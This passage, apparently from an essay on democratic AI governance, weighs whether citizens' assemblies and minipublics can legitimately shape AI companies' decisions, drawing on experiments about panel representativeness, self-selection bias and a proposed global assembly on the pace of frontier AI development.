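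Another objection is that a panel may serve those in authority. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that legitimacy depends on citizens actively demanding justifications from the authorities, and that minipublics can undermine this because they are so useful to those authorities. Spada and Peixoto cite practitioners who similarly complain that governments have used assemblies to manage protest movements. An AI company could easily do the same by choosing the question, hiring the recruiters, adopting the recommendations that suited it and then saying that the public had asked for them.

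A company could answer much of this objection by giving an outside body control of recruitment and the agenda, and by promising to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. There is some evidence that people care whether anyone acts on a panel's advice. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, described a political decision to people who always ended up on the losing side of it. Involving a minipublic made the decision seem more legitimate to them, but largely when the decision followed its recommendation.

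People do not seem to want panels to make the decisions, though. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, ran the same experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland and found that people considered minipublics moderately attractive but were "very reluctant" to give them power. The two findings are compatible if people want decision-makers to listen to a panel but still take responsibility themselves. The fourth premise is therefore easier to defend in a weaker form, where a developer may reject the panel's conclusions but must publicly explain why.

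The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should concentrate on enduring publics rather than temporary panels. A trade union or a patients' association will still exist when an AI company releases its next model, after an assembly has disbanded. But a panel can help such groups by publishing its reasoning, which they can use to challenge the company.

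### How people react to an unrepresentative panel

Whether a panel deserves the public's trust is a separate question from whether it gets that trust. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, examined the second question in a preregistered experiment, recording his hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The 1,308 respondents, all in Ireland, first said whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. They then read that parliament had decided the opposite of what they wanted.

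Some respondents read that no citizens' assembly had been involved. Others read that an assembly had recommended the decision parliament took, and that the assembly either mirrored the population or had a bias of a stated size. When the bias was in members' views, the winning side was overrepresented. Respondents rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, and the table shows how much each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the rating with no assembly.

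| Assembly described to respondents | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Closely mirrors the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 28% graduates, compared with 23% of adults | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 43% graduates, compared with 23% of adults | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 60% initially in favour, compared with 55% of adults* | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 75% initially in favour, compared with 55% of adults* | −0.01 | −0.01 |

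*When parliament rejected the scheme, opponents made up 50% or 65% of the assembly, compared with 45% of adults.

A bias of five points in members' views removed about half the gain in perceived fairness, and a bias of 20 points removed all of it. The two gains of 0.05 in acceptance were too small to distinguish from zero.

Self-selection could easily produce biases of this size. If 55% of the public supports a scheme, supporters make up 60% of the volunteers when they are about 1.2 times as willing to join as opponents, and 75% when they are about 2.5 times as willing. At Austria's Good Council, the ratio for views about wealth was about two.

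The small biases may have done so much damage partly because every biased version mentioned "problems with recruitment", while the representative version said there had been none. Respondents may have reacted to the word "problems" as much as to the numbers. This would explain why a 20-point surplus of graduates did hardly more harm than a five-point surplus. The wording cannot explain why, for members' views, the larger bias was clearly worse than the smaller one. People seem to mind a panel that was tilted against their views from the start much more than one with too many graduates.

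The gain from a representative assembly was also larger for respondents who wanted a basic income (0.25) than for those who did not (0.08), although both groups had lost. Germann's sample was self-selected too. Only 5% of respondents said they had not voted in the 2020 general election, compared with 37% of the population. The people most likely to distrust an assembly may therefore be largely missing from the experiment.

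If an organiser says nothing about who refused to join a panel, citizens' trust depends on their not knowing. Real citizens seldom read a panel's composition in a table, so that trust might last, but a journalist with the recruitment figures could end it. Such a story would hurt a developer more if it had called its panel representative than if it had described the panel accurately.

### Whom people regard as representing them

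In a 2026 study, Kalayci and colleagues examined how people judge individual assembly members rather than the whole panel. They asked British respondents to choose between invented members. Each trait in a profile had an even chance of matching the respondent's own, so the researchers could estimate how much each mismatch put people off.

Shared party and shared concern about the climate mattered more than any demographic trait, as described earlier. People who were very concerned about climate change strongly preferred others who were very concerned, but people who were fairly concerned had no comparable objection to someone more concerned than themselves. If the same is true of AI, a panel with too many worried people might bother the mildly worried less than a panel with too many relaxed people would bother the very worried. The researchers treat this difference in the climate results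 as exploratory, and nobody appears to have tested for it with AI.

Kalayci and colleagues also tried to predict the choices of people whose answers they had set aside. A simple formula with eight or nine weights, one for each trait, was right 69% to 76% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with more than 200 coefficients was only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate. An organiser could use such a formula to look for kinds of citizens whom nobody on the panel would represent.

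Selecting members this way would be a mistake. The researchers warn that maximising similarity could reproduce people's preference for others like themselves. Some respondents also rejected the premise of the exercise. One, who cared only about agreement, wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background". Even if each member pleased somebody, the panel might deliberate badly or represent each side in the wrong proportion.

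### Keeping organised groups from taking over

Spada and Peixoto conclude that organisers should stop justifying minipublics by their representativeness, but they don't want minipublics abandoned. One other justification they propose is that minipublics can prevent organised minorities from dominating a decision.

Suppose a campaign has 1,000 members in a city of a million adults. If the city holds an open meeting with 200 seats, the campaign can fill the hall. If the city instead sends letters to 10,000 randomly chosen adults, about ten will reach members of the campaign. Even if all ten join a pool with 300 other volunteers, they will get an average of 1.3 seats on a 40-person panel. Random invitation limits the campaign's seats whether or not the other 300 volunteers resemble the public.

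A lottery doesn't protect a panel from its organiser, who still chooses the question and the witnesses. It also doesn't prevent unplanned skew. If people who fear AI are three times as likely to accept an invitation as people who don't, they can dominate a panel without belonging to any campaign. Protection against campaigns is much weaker in the opt-in panels that AI companies have mostly used, because a campaign's members can sign up.

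### Repairing a known exclusion

Spada and Peixoto also suggest aiming a minipublic at a particular group that existing institutions leave out. A company that learns mostly from its users' feedback could convene people who have stopped using its product, or job applicants whom employers have screened with it. It could then truthfully say that it had heard from people missing from its usual data, without claiming that they were a representative sample of any group.

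Self-selection still matters within the group, because the rejected applicants who accept the invitation may be the most confident or the angriest. The company could therefore learn from them what kinds of harm occur, but not how common they are. That is enough for many decisions, because a developer can fix a fault that one applicant describes without knowing whether it affected 5% or 15% of applicants.

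### Reasoning better together

A panel might also deserve attention because its members reason well. If the aim is to learn how a policy would affect different people, the best panel may not be representative. *Local Evidence and Diversity in Minipublics* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2022) analyses a mathematical model in which a policymaker chooses a group of citizens, each of whom can find out how a policy would work locally. Citizens are unsure whether the policymaker will share their interests, which discourages those with the most to add from looking for evidence. In the model, the best panel over-represents people from the demographic margins and under-represents people from around the middle.

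This result makes a perfect demographic match less important, but self-selection is still a problem. Real panels tend to have too few people with little education and too few who distrust politics, and some of them may be the members such a policymaker would want more of. The model also suggests that recruiting them is not enough, because people who suspect the organiser's motives may contribute less.

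There is less direct evidence that assemblies improve reasoning than their supporters sometimes imply. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher et al., 2025) notes that most studies concern juries or deliberative polls rather than assemblies, and that many cannot adequately separate the effect of taking part from differences in who takes part. If members leave better informed than the public, some of that difference may have existed when they arrived.

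### Better than developers deciding alone

The most common defence of an imperfect panel is that the alternative is worse. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that a small internal team wrote Anthropic's latest constitution, with input from the model and a few outside experts. In an earlier proposal published by Democracy Without Borders, she pointed to the conflict of interest between profit and public safety and suggested adding a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board with one.

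Even a skewed panel has an advantage over a meeting of executives, because it has members who don't profit from the product. But a developer could also follow a legislature, consult a regulator or pay for a good random survey, and a panel should have to do better than those too. Spada and Peixoto consider second-best arguments of this kind and find that they leave the problem of representativeness unsolved.

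A panel can also make a decision worse. In the medical-advice example, a developer with no information might guess that the public was evenly split, which is 2 points off. After consulting a panel with an education quota, it would believe that 70% wanted the chatbot to refuse, which is 22 points off. If the developer used the panel to collect arguments and ignored the percentage, it would gain from the members' experience without being misled about how much of the public agreed with them.

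### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a much more ambitious panel. The heads of several leading AI companies had just said that development should slow down. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that neither the companies nor the American and Chinese governments can slow development alone, because each fears that its rivals will keep racing.

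They compare the situation to a "stag hunt" in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two governments, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a government believes its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it will slow down only if p is above 75%. The two governments can therefore slow down together without being forced, if each has good reason to trust the other.

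Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could do the verifying. But evaluators whom the labs engage, and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds, would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents "humanity's diversity" and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

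Self-selection affects a panel's role as a witness differently from its role in setting a pace. A witness has to be honest, independent and able to understand the evaluators' findings, but its opinions don't have to be average. The best argument for using a lottery here is that it protects against capture, since neither a lab nor a government could choose the members. But a government could still pressure its citizens after the draw, and members would depend on experts to tell them whether a lab had kept its promises.

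Deciding how fast to develop AI means deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit, so it matters a great deal who declined to join the assembly. People who agree to discuss the dangers of AI may be more worried than those who decline, or more enthusiastic about the technology. A 70% to 30% vote for a slowdown would not show that most of humanity agreed unless the organisers knew something about the people who declined. The assembly could still include people who are now excluded from the decision, because most of the world's people cannot vote in the countries where the leading labs are based.

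A claim to represent humanity's diversity also assumes that organisers can invite people almost everywhere. No global population register exists, and governments hold many of the best national lists, so an assembly that wants to be independent of governments may need their help to recruit. Spada and Peixoto mention a global assembly that avoided this problem by using satellite images to distribute invitations at random. This method can reach people in places without a register, but they can still decline, and in some countries they may be afraid to accept.

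Dividing seats among countries is another difficulty. If an assembly of 100 allotted seats by population, China and India would each have about 17 or 18 and the United States about 4. The US government would have to trust a body with about four Americans, all of them volunteers. Giving more seats to the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, might make the assembly more credible to their governments but less representative of humanity.

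In an earlier version of the idea, the United Nations would commission the assembly. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota argued in Fortune (2023) that the UN was the most likely source of global legitimacy, but that separate groups should design and run the process. Because the UN answers to its member governments, recruitment would also have to be separate from it.

In the August 2026 essay on public input, Landemore worries that there may be too little time for a global assembly, and suggests starting with a consultation through the chatbots that already reach about a billion people each. Online deliberation would follow, and then national assemblies and a global one if time allowed. She concedes that a text based on "a massive but possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and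 that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents.

The comparison is a fair reason to begin with an imperfect process, but it gives little support to the claim that the first draft represents everyone. Women knew that the law excluded them, and they organised to change it. People who have never used a chatbot, or who ignore an invitation from one, may not know that a consultation took place. They are likely to be missing from the later stages too unless the organisers look for them.
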